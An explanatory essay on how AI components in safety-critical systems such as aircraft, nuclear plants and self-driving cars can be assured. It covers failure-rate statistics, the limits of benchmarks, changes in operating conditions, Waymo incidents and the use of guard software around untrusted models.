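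| Step | What the engineers produce | For the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | A description of the world around the system | How the aircraft flies, the weather, the pilots, the sensors and how often they fail |
| 2. System requirements | The effects the system should have on that world | Keep the altitude within a certain range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | A list of circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose pitches down without a command |
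| 4. Safety requirements | Limits on what may happen, and how often | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Requirements validation | Reasons to believe that the limits deal with every hazard | A check that they cover a sensor stuck at a wrong reading |
| 6. Specification | A description of how the system will work | Compare two altimeters and disengage if they disagree |
| 7. Verification | Evidence that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements | Code reviews, automatic analysis of the code, tests |
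| 8. Safety case | An argument that connects all of the above | The basis for letting the aircraft fly passengers |

Engineers usually repeat these steps several times. For example, if they add a fire suppression system for one hazard, they must then consider what happens when that system fails. The names of steps 5 and 7 are easy to confuse. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines validation as checking that engineers built the right system, and verification as checking that they built it correctly.

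### Why authorities approve aircraft and not software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because hazards lie in the environment. The same altitude-hold program could be safe in an aircraft with two altimeters and dangerous in one with a single altimeter, so nobody can call the program safe by itself. Like good metal in a wing, well-written software is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

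General-purpose AI models fit badly into this process. Their developers don't know whether a customer will use a model to draft letters or to run a chemical plant, so the company that builds the application has to carry out steps 1 to 5. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for everyone, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour. Benchmark scores measure general quality, like that of the metal. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance also concerns general quality and leaves out the hazards of a specific use.

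### The 737 MAX and the wrong requirements

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failed verification. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, sometimes together with earlier steps or wider organisational failures. Their main example is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing everyone on board.

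MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The FAA lists this reliance as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft. If the sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the software would push the nose down as designed. According to the Indonesian accident report quoted by AirInsight, Boeing had considered unintended movements of this kind in its hazard analysis but rated their effect as "Major". That is two levels below "Catastrophic" on the aviation scale, so Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

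The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming they would respond within three seconds, but the pilots of the first aircraft took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The chairman of the US accident investigation board, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the crews faced several alarms and alerts at once.

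More testing would have helped only if somebody had questioned these assumptions. A test with a simulated pilot who always reacts within three seconds can run a million times without revealing that real pilots take longer. A benchmark has the same weakness if its designers misunderstand the task, because a system can then get full marks for doing the wrong thing.

The claim about aircraft accidents depends partly on how investigators classify faults, since they could also call the single sensor a design fault. It also reflects how well verification has worked for conventional software, where engineers can read the code and industry accepts that checking it is slow and expensive. That record doesn't extend to AI components, whose developers also have to get the requirements right but lack an equally good way to check the result.

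### How rare must failures be?

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this requires a rate of around one failure per billion hours, because all the aircraft of a modern type together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

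For cars, the target is more a matter of judgement. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may insist that self-driving cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, and quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought ten times was nowhere near enough.

Targets for protective systems are usually less strict, because these systems act only when something else has gone wrong. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the targets were one failure in 1,000 demands for the main, software-based protection system and one in 10,000 for a simpler hardwired backup, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

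A small error rate per decision can be far too high for a system that makes many decisions. Lohn calculates that software processing ten images per second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even the loosest aviation target, one failure in 1,000 hours.

### What a perfect test record shows

Suppose a system fails on each demand with the same probability p, and one demand doesn't affect another. It will then handle n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect record, an engineer can ask how large p could be without making that record very surprising. If "very surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

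(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure on demand. As Salako and Zhao explain, the 95% refers to the test procedure. If the system's true probability of failure is above the bound, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all n tests.

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions. If a model answered all of them correctly, and they counted as independent demands from its real work, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 3 ÷ 544, or about 0.55%. The model could still fail about once in every 180 demands. To support a bound of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 demands without a failure. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the model would need about 46,000.

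The same rule works for hours of operation. The table shows how much failure-free testing some targets would need at 95% confidence.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 demands (Sizewell B, software-based protection) | 3,000 demands |
| One in 10,000 demands (Sizewell B, hardwired backup) | 30,000 demands |
| One fatal accident per 10 billion miles (about 100 times safer than human drivers) | 30 billion miles |
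| One failure per billion hours (catastrophic failure of an airliner) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, was one of two 1993 papers that made the difficulty widely known. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

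Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run without failure is likely to keep doing so. They used *Bayesian* statistics, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate, called the *prior*, and updates them with the test results. For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

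t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. This agrees with the rule above, because the same calculation gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ t₀.

Both papers leave open the possibility that testing is enough for some critical systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system needs to act only about once a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit, and noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Cheaper computers also help with testing AI agents. If a task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of an agent can attempt 30,000 tasks in 30 hours. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that as the number of tests grows,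 the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct.

### What prior evidence can add

An assessor who has good reasons to trust a system before testing it needs fewer tests. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if engineers have examined a design and are 95% confident it contains no faults, they can expect another 10n hours without failure after the first n. Without that prior knowledge, they would have only an even chance of another n. A maker could therefore test an aircraft system for 10,000 hours without failure, use the result to justify the 100,000 hours flown in its first year, and use that year's record to justify the next year's flights.

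An assessor's prior confidence in conventional software comes mainly from understanding its design. The National Academies point out that data specify what a machine-learning component should do, and that no data set covers every possible input, so verification has to rely on testing. An assessor therefore starts with much less confidence in an AI component and needs correspondingly more tests.

A developer's good record doesn't fill this gap. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has met its target in all n past projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that it will succeed in the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give only about a 92% chance, and this assumes the new project resembles the old ones.

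The choice of prior also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands are needed before an assessor can claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. A common starting point is the *uniform prior*, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their cautious method keeps only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumes whatever is least favourable to the system within each range.

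| Failures observed | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 to 86,230 |

The cautious method's figures depend on where the assessor divides the ranges. With some divisions, no number of successes after a single failure can support the claim.

Even with the uniform prior, one failure doubles the amount of testing required. Developers might prefer to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. The fix may have missed the fault or introduced another one.

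### Four assumptions that benchmarks break

The 3 ÷ n rule holds only if the demands come from the operational profile, each demand is independent of the others, the system stays the same, and the judge of each result is reliable. Public benchmarks usually break all four assumptions.

| Assumption | How public benchmarks break it |
|---|---|
| Demands come from the operational profile | Authors choose problems because they are hard, new or easy to mark. *Humanity's First Exam* kept only questions that some model had failed. |
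| Demands are independent | Benchmarks repeat tasks or contain families of similar questions. |
| The system stays the same | Developers release new versions, and customers use other harnesses. Two changed settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13% to 38%. |
| The judge is reliable | Stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems. |

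A benchmark that doesn't follow the operational profile can overstate or understate a system's failure rate. A system may fail less often in service than on a test made up of hard questions. But if a pedestrian detector always fails at dusk, and dusk makes up 5% of its driving, passing 30,000 tests in daylight would not reveal that 5% failure rate. Leakage also makes a benchmark unrepresentative, because questions whose answers a model has memorised are unlike the new cases it will face in service.

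When test results depend on each other, running more tests can add no evidence. In the most extreme case Salako and Zhao consider, every test has the same result as the one before. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands then has about a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains.

Salako and Zhao also modelled assessors who were 5% confident that successive results were positively correlated. As the failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' most cautious confidence in the system rose but eventually fell towards zero. After an extremely long perfect run, it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy, or that the judge misses failures, than that the system is really that good. Preliminary results suggest that the effect may be much weaker if the assessor also believes the software could be completely free of faults. That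 belief is easier to justify for a short conventional program than for a large neural network.

A judge that misses failures at random does limited harm. If it misses 20% of them, the bound rises by a quarter, from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (0.8n). A judge that always misses one type of failure is much worse, because no number of tests can bound how often that type occurs. The Django test that tried only the password "secret" was a judge of this kind.

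### From "scored 95%" to "safe enough"

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a *measured claim*, which reports what somebody observed, from a *useful claim*, which the decision depends on. In one demanding method of software testing, for example, engineers check that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. The measured claim is that they ran these tests and found no errors, and the useful claim is that all of the program's code can run. An established theory of this kind of testing connects the two claims. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI assurance needs theories that connect its test results to useful claims in the same way.

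Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to reorder drugs without a pharmacist's approval. The developer reports that the agent scored 95% on a benchmark of stock calculations. To conclude that it is safe enough for this task, the hospital would also need to establish the following:

- The benchmark's questions resemble the hospital's requests, including the rare ones, and occur in similar proportions.
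- The agent had not seen the questions or their answers in training.
- The hospital will use the same model, harness and settings as the developer did.
- The answer key is right.
- The 5% of wrong answers are no more common for drugs that patients can't do without.
- Correct stock calculations are what keeps patients safe, and a late delivery or a recalled batch can't cause harm that the benchmark ignores.
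- Someone with the authority to decide has accepted the resulting rate of harm.

The score supports none of these premises. If the target were one harmful failure in 10,000 requests, the wrong answers would be 500 times too frequent. The hospital would then have to show that at least 499 of every 500 wrong answers are harmless or are caught by something else, such as a guard that blocks unusual orders.

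Bloomfield and Rushby also ask assessors to consider whether the evidence fits the opposite claim equally well. Suppose a reliable agent would have an 80% chance of scoring 95% or more, and so would an unreliable agent that had trained on the leaked questions. Such a score would not help assessors tell the two apart. If the unreliable agent had only a 10% chance of scoring that highly on a private set of new questions, the same score on that set would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

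### What benchmarks can still do

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a benchmark can be useful in safety work without proving a system safe. Showing that a system is inadequate takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good enough. A system that fails on 1% of demands has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. A system that fails on only one in 10,000 demands has about a one in 200,000 chance of failing three or more of those tests. Three failures are therefore enough to reject a claim that a system is that reliable, if the tests are independent, representative and correctly marked. The tests must be representative because a system that fails deliberately hard questions may still be adequate if it will only meet easy ones in use.

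Tests meant to find faults don't have to be representative. Fei and colleagues' robot experiments showed that models were ignoring their instructions, which was worth knowing regardless of how often users ask for tomato sauce instead of soup. Engineers can add such a fault to the hazard analysis in step 3, then change the system or limit its use.

However, finding and fixing faults gets slower as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control program that its developers repeatedly tested and repaired. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about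 once in 5,000 years of operation.

Repairing an AI model often means training it further. If developers train it on the problems it failed, they can no longer use those problems to check whether the repair worked more generally. The extra training can also change how the model responds to demands it used to handle correctly, so its earlier successes may no longer count as evidence about the new version.

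## What happens to the evidence when operating conditions change?

A change in operating conditions, such as the weather, can make a model's old test results obsolete, just as retraining can. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calls this one of the main problems of reliability testing, because each result applies only to the operational profile used in the test.

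### The same software in different weather

A system's overall probability of failure is a weighted sum. If p is the share of use that falls under a condition, and q is the chance of failure in that condition, then

probability of failure = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1 in 10,000 demands in clear weather and on 1 in 100 in fog.

| Share of fog | Failures in clear weather | Failures in fog | Total |
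|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | about 0.0002 |
| 20% | 0.80 × 0.0001 = 0.00008 | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 | about 0.0021 |

If a company moves its cars from a dry city to a foggy coast, the detector could become ten times as likely to fail, even with the same code. Fog causes half of the failures even in the dry city.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of an aircraft's trained model as the sum of each input's failure probability, weighted by how often that input occurs. Once the model stops learning, it always gives the same response to the same input, so each input's failure probability is either 0 or 1, and all the randomness comes from which inputs the aircraft meets. Pai therefore considers a careful description of how often each input occurs to be a key part of defining the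 conditions in which the model may operate.

Now suppose that snow makes up 1% of use and nobody has tested the detector in it. The chance of failure in snow could be anything from 0 to 1, so snow could add up to 0.01 to the overall probability of failure. If fog also makes up 1% of use, the overall probability lies between about 0.0002 and 0.0102, and more tests in clear weather or fog can't narrow that range. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, the maker would have to test in snow, show that snow makes up less than about 0.08% of use, or give a good reason to expect similar behaviour in snow.

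### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Effect on the sum | What the old tests still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of known conditions | More driving in fog | New shares of use | The failure rate in each condition |
| New condition | The first snow | An extra term with an unknown failure rate | The failure rates in the old conditions |
| Altered equipment or interface | A camera mounted lower down | New failure rates wherever the equipment matters | Little, until someone tests the new set-up |
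| Updated model | A retrained detector | Possibly new failure rates everywhere | Little, unless the developer can show what stayed the same |

Whether a change counts as a new mix of known conditions or a new condition depends on how finely engineers categorize them. If they record only "rain", a shift from drizzle to downpours looks like no change. Altered equipment can be just as hard to notice, as with the miscalibrated robot arm whose first camera image looked normal.

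### From tested to untested cases

No test programme can include every foggy street, so approval relies on an argument like this:

1. The tests cover a limited number of cases.
2. Approval also covers nearby cases that nobody has tried.
3. This extension assumes that the system handles similar inputs similarly.
4. Perturbation tests check that assumption, because they compare a case with its close neighbours.
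5. If small changes often turn success into failure, success on a tested case is therefore weak evidence about its neighbours.

A statistician could object to the third step. If engineers draw their tests at random from the operational profile, the 3 ÷ n bound holds however erratic the system is. A detector that fails whenever exactly seven parked cars are in view will fail about as often in the tests as on the road, so the engineers don't need to assume anything about similar inputs.

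This objection is correct, but only for use that resembles the sample. Engineers need the similarity assumption when the conditions change, when the tests come from a benchmark, or when the target is too strict for random testing alone. Most plans to use AI in safety-critical software involve at least one of these.

Fragility defeats the argument if nobody can specify which inputs will cause failures. Zhang and colleagues put random text in front of exam questions and found no easy way to predict which answers would change. An authority can't exclude such questions from an approval without a way to identify them beforehand. The developer then has to rely on random samples from the exact operational profile, or on a guard that catches the errors.

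If a system fails only under recognisable conditions, an authority could still approve it for use outside them. It could approve a detector that fails in thick fog, provided that the car stays out of thick fog. Engineers would have to test close to that limit, because success in thin fog may not show how thick the fog can get before the detector fails. One robot model, for example, kept two-thirds of its successes under mild blur but almost none under strong blur.

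The car must also recognise when it has reached the limit and have a safe fallback. Lohn points out that detecting an unfamiliar input does little to predict how the model will respond to it. Detection is most useful when the system can switch to a safe mode, such as handing control to a driver, and highly automated systems have fewer chances to do that.

### Bounds for a different mix of demands

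Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated what a perfect test record shows when the mix of demands in service differs from the mix in the tests. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, which must respond to several classes of incident. If a system passes all nᵢ tests in class i, and that class makes up a share pᵢ of demands in service, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure is approximately

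bound = 3 × (largest value of pᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

When the two mixes match, pᵢ ÷ nᵢ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to 3 ÷ n. Otherwise, the class with the fewest tests relative to its use determines the bound, because frequent failures there could most easily have gone unnoticed.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six are in the rarest class. If each class is as common in service as in the tests, the bound is about 0.001. The table shows how far the bound could rise if any one class became 10 percentage points more common in service.

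| Test plan | Total tests | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 extra tests in the rarest class | 3,300 | 0.0022 |
| 300 extra tests in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

The 0.040 comes from the rarest class, which would grow from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands. A system that failed 39% of the time in that class would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The simpler formula above gives 0.051 because it is more conservative when a class has few tests. An older formula gives 0.0021 for the same case, which Bishop and Povyakalo cite as an example of a plausible calculation that is far too optimistic.

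Adding tests in rare classes often takes little extra work. The 300 tests added to the rarest class make the test programme only 10% longer, but they cut the worst-case bound from about 40 times the original to just over twice the original.

The method doesn't assume that success in one class carries over to another. Within each class, it relies on the same assumptions as the 3 ÷ n bound, and the system must pass every test. Even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* would probably fail at least one of a long series of such questions. The method also can't help with a class that nobody listed. If an untested class turns up in service, the bound must include that class's whole share of use, as in the snow example.

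### Adding robustness to the sum

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include perturbation results directly in the weighted sum. They divide a classifier's possible inputs into many small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs will fall into it and how often the classifier misclassifies random inputs from it. They then multiply the two estimates and add up the results for all the cells.

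The first demonstration of the method uses a challenge from the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a model must sort points in a square into two types. The types could stand for red and green traffic lights, and the dangerous mistake would be calling a red light green. With 62,500 cells of equal weight, the estimated error rate was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile raised the estimate to 0.49%, because the mistakes clustered near the border between the two types, where inputs were also most common.

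Both figures are well below the model's ordinary test error of 1.8%. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test data follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability, so the difference needs another explanation. Part of it may come from cells without any data, where the method treats the model's most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there.

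Photographs have far too many possible cells to test them all. For two standard sets of small images, the researchers therefore compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. Normally trained models made more mistakes within the cells than expected from their ordinary test error. Training on altered images corrected this, but on one of the two sets it raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. A developer may therefore have to accept more mistakes on familiar images to get fewer on slightly altered ones.

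The method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be untrue in practice, because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category. The method also assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. This is reasonable for slightly blurred photographs but not for written requests, where adding a few words, such as "keep one box in reserve", can change the answer. The method suits cameras and other sensors better than agents, because there is no obvious way to divide up requests to a coding agent so that nearby requests always need the same solution.

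### One estimate for each situation

A coarser approach divides conditions into situations that people can recognise, such as a rainy night. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate of success for each situation, updates it as data arrive, and weights it by how often the situation occurs. The data can come from *shadow mode*, in which the software runs in a real vehicle without controlling it.

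They tried this on a detector that finds people in photographs taken from cars.

| Situation | People in the photographs | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% |

The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, or 23%. To avoid extreme estimates from small samples, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the estimate to 25%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 45%. The range may be even wider, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same photograph. Even so, the detector almost certainly does much worse in these conditions than on a clear day.

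The overall figure does not show this weakness because people in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total. The average would still be 65.3% if the detector had missed all 22 of them. Weighting the separate estimates also gives 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because this method includes the uncertainty about rare situations and how often they occur. An engineer could respond by keeping the car off the road in such fog or by collecting more data in those conditions.

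This works only if the system correctly identifies which situation it is in. Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk, and even small amounts visibly raised the estimate. By simple arithmetic, moving 1% of the clear-day results would raise the estimate from 25% to about 50%. A car that misclassified clear mornings as foggy would make its detector look much safer in fog than it is.

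Engineers also need to notice when the mix of situations the software meets, called its operational profile, changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring this profile during use and recalculating the risk after each change. It estimates the failure probability in a condition as 1 ÷ (2 + t) after t tests without failure, so an untested condition starts at one half. If the risk rises, engineers can keep testing until it returns to its old level, though there is no limit to how many tests this could take. Alternatively, they can run a fixed number of tests after each change and lower the risk gradually.

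### How Ariane 5 lost its guidance

Conventional software can also fail when its operating conditions change. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to guidance software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because Ariane 4 had needed a quick way to restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

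Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it. The guidance computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup computer couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

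The engineers had looked for errors of this kind. They found seven numbers that might become too large and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4 for the number that later became too large. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit with that flight path. When investigators later ran the software with the real flight path, it failed in the same way.

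Every successful Ariane 4 flight was good evidence that the software worked at Ariane 4's speeds. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, and neither would a third copy of the same computer. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board argued that the makers of every mission-critical device should have to declare its operating limits, which would have exposed the conflict with the new flight path.

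Such a declaration would be harder to write for an AI component. In Ariane's software, the limit was a number, and an engineer with the new flight path could have calculated that the rocket would exceed it. Nobody can tell how much fog a trained network tolerates by reading it, so the developer has to look for the limit by testing on both sides of it.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in parts of the city, adding to traffic jams, and the company paused its service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025).

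Waymo's driverless cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they proceed. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, and the company had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a larger power cut. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars had to wait in the road.

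Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. The city's dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

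A system in which cars ask remote workers for help can go from working well to hardly working when requests increase. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 300 requests an hour, cars hardly have to wait. At 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 requests every hour, so after two hours a new request takes an hour to reach a person.

The power cut produced a new mix of known conditions, since Waymo's cars had dealt with dark signals before. But the weighted sum is valid only if the failure rate in each condition stays the same when that condition becomes more common. In San Francisco, a car's chance of getting stuck at a dark signal depended on how many other cars were asking for help. Testing one car at 7,000 dark junctions would not have revealed this, because a single car never has to wait behind others for help. Philip Koopman, an expert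 on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A safety case therefore has to cover the remote workers and the hotline as well as the driving.

Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional power cut so that cars no longer need to request help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue of requests but also removes a human check. Some of the 7,000 crossings may have succeeded because a person confirmed them, so they are weaker evidence about crossings made without that confirmation.

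### Did the update work?

A software fix creates a new version that needs evidence of its own. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The company said it had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

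Waymo has also recalled vehicles more than once for entering closed freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 after some entered closed freeway lanes. The other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

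The timing of the school bus incidents does not prove that the fix failed. If Waymo's cars met more stopped school buses after the update, most incidents could fall in that period even if each car had become safer. To tell whether the new version is safer, the regulator would have to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after 17 November 2025.

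## What evidence can support certification?

Waymo's school bus update needs new driving data. Changes in software or conditions affect some other forms of evidence less, and a safety case can combine several of them.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on | Changes it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free random tests | An upper bound on the failure rate | Tests that match real use | Few, unless engineers retest or recalculate |
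| Guard | The AI component can't cause a particular harm | The guard's own sensors and its power to intervene | Updates to the AI model |
| Robustness proof for a neural network | The same output for every input close to a given one | A sensible measure of closeness | Only those within the proven distance |
| Proof about a conventional program | The program meets its specification for every permitted input | The specification and a model of the computer | Any new mix of permitted inputs |
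| Monitoring | Early signs that a safety claim no longer holds | A monitor that notices them | It detects changes but doesn't prevent harm by itself |
| Restriction to tested conditions | The old evidence still applies | Recognising the limits in time | None, because it keeps the system away from them |
| Perturbation tests | How far performance falls under chosen changes | Changes like those in service | The kinds and sizes tested |

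### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", which means assuming the model will sometimes fail and designing the rest of the system to cope. They favour safe use, treating the AI component as an untrusted black box and putting a guard outside it. The guard is preferably conventional software, which engineers can assure because they know how it works.

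A guard can be much simpler than the component it checks, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Drawing up a monthly rota for 30 nurses means searching through a huge number of combinations, but a short program can check whether a finished rota gives anyone two shifts in a row. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. The AI system has to deal with wind, obstacles and the mission, while the guard only compares the aircraft's position with the boundary and switches to a conventional guidance system if necessary. The guard doesn't depend on which model is flying, so the evidence for it still holds after a model update, provided that the new version can't approach the boundary faster than the guard was designed for.

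A guard also lowers the reliability that the AI component needs:

chance of harm = chance that the AI acts dangerously × chance that the guard misses it

Suppose the hospital with the drug-ordering agent accepts one harmful order in 10,000 requests. Without a guard, it would need about 30,000 failure-free tests of the agent by the 3 ÷ n rule. If a guard blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous orders, the agent can produce one dangerous order per 100 requests and still meet that limit. The hospital would then need 300 failure-free requests to support the agent's rate and 300 dangerous orders, all blocked, to support the guard's. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

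The 300 dangerous orders must resemble the agent's own mistakes. A guard that stops every order for 10,000 boxes may let through an order for 40 boxes of the wrong drug. If the hospital measures the guard's success on other errors, it has to assume that the agent and the guard fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible amount of testing can establish that independence, because some situations are hard for both.

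Guards tend to intervene crudely, so engineers often put a gentler layer in front of them. A nuclear power station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the station's safety target, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same arrangement for cars. A car's main AI system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A cautious AI layer between the two could change lanes earlier, and nobody would have to prove that this layer always works.

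### How guards fail

A guard can miss hazards if its data is wrong. If it uses the same list of nearby objects as the main system, and a pedestrian is missing from that list, the guard will approve a path straight through the pedestrian. A guard can also fail when the pedestrian is detected. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on those predictions would have had no reason to intervene.

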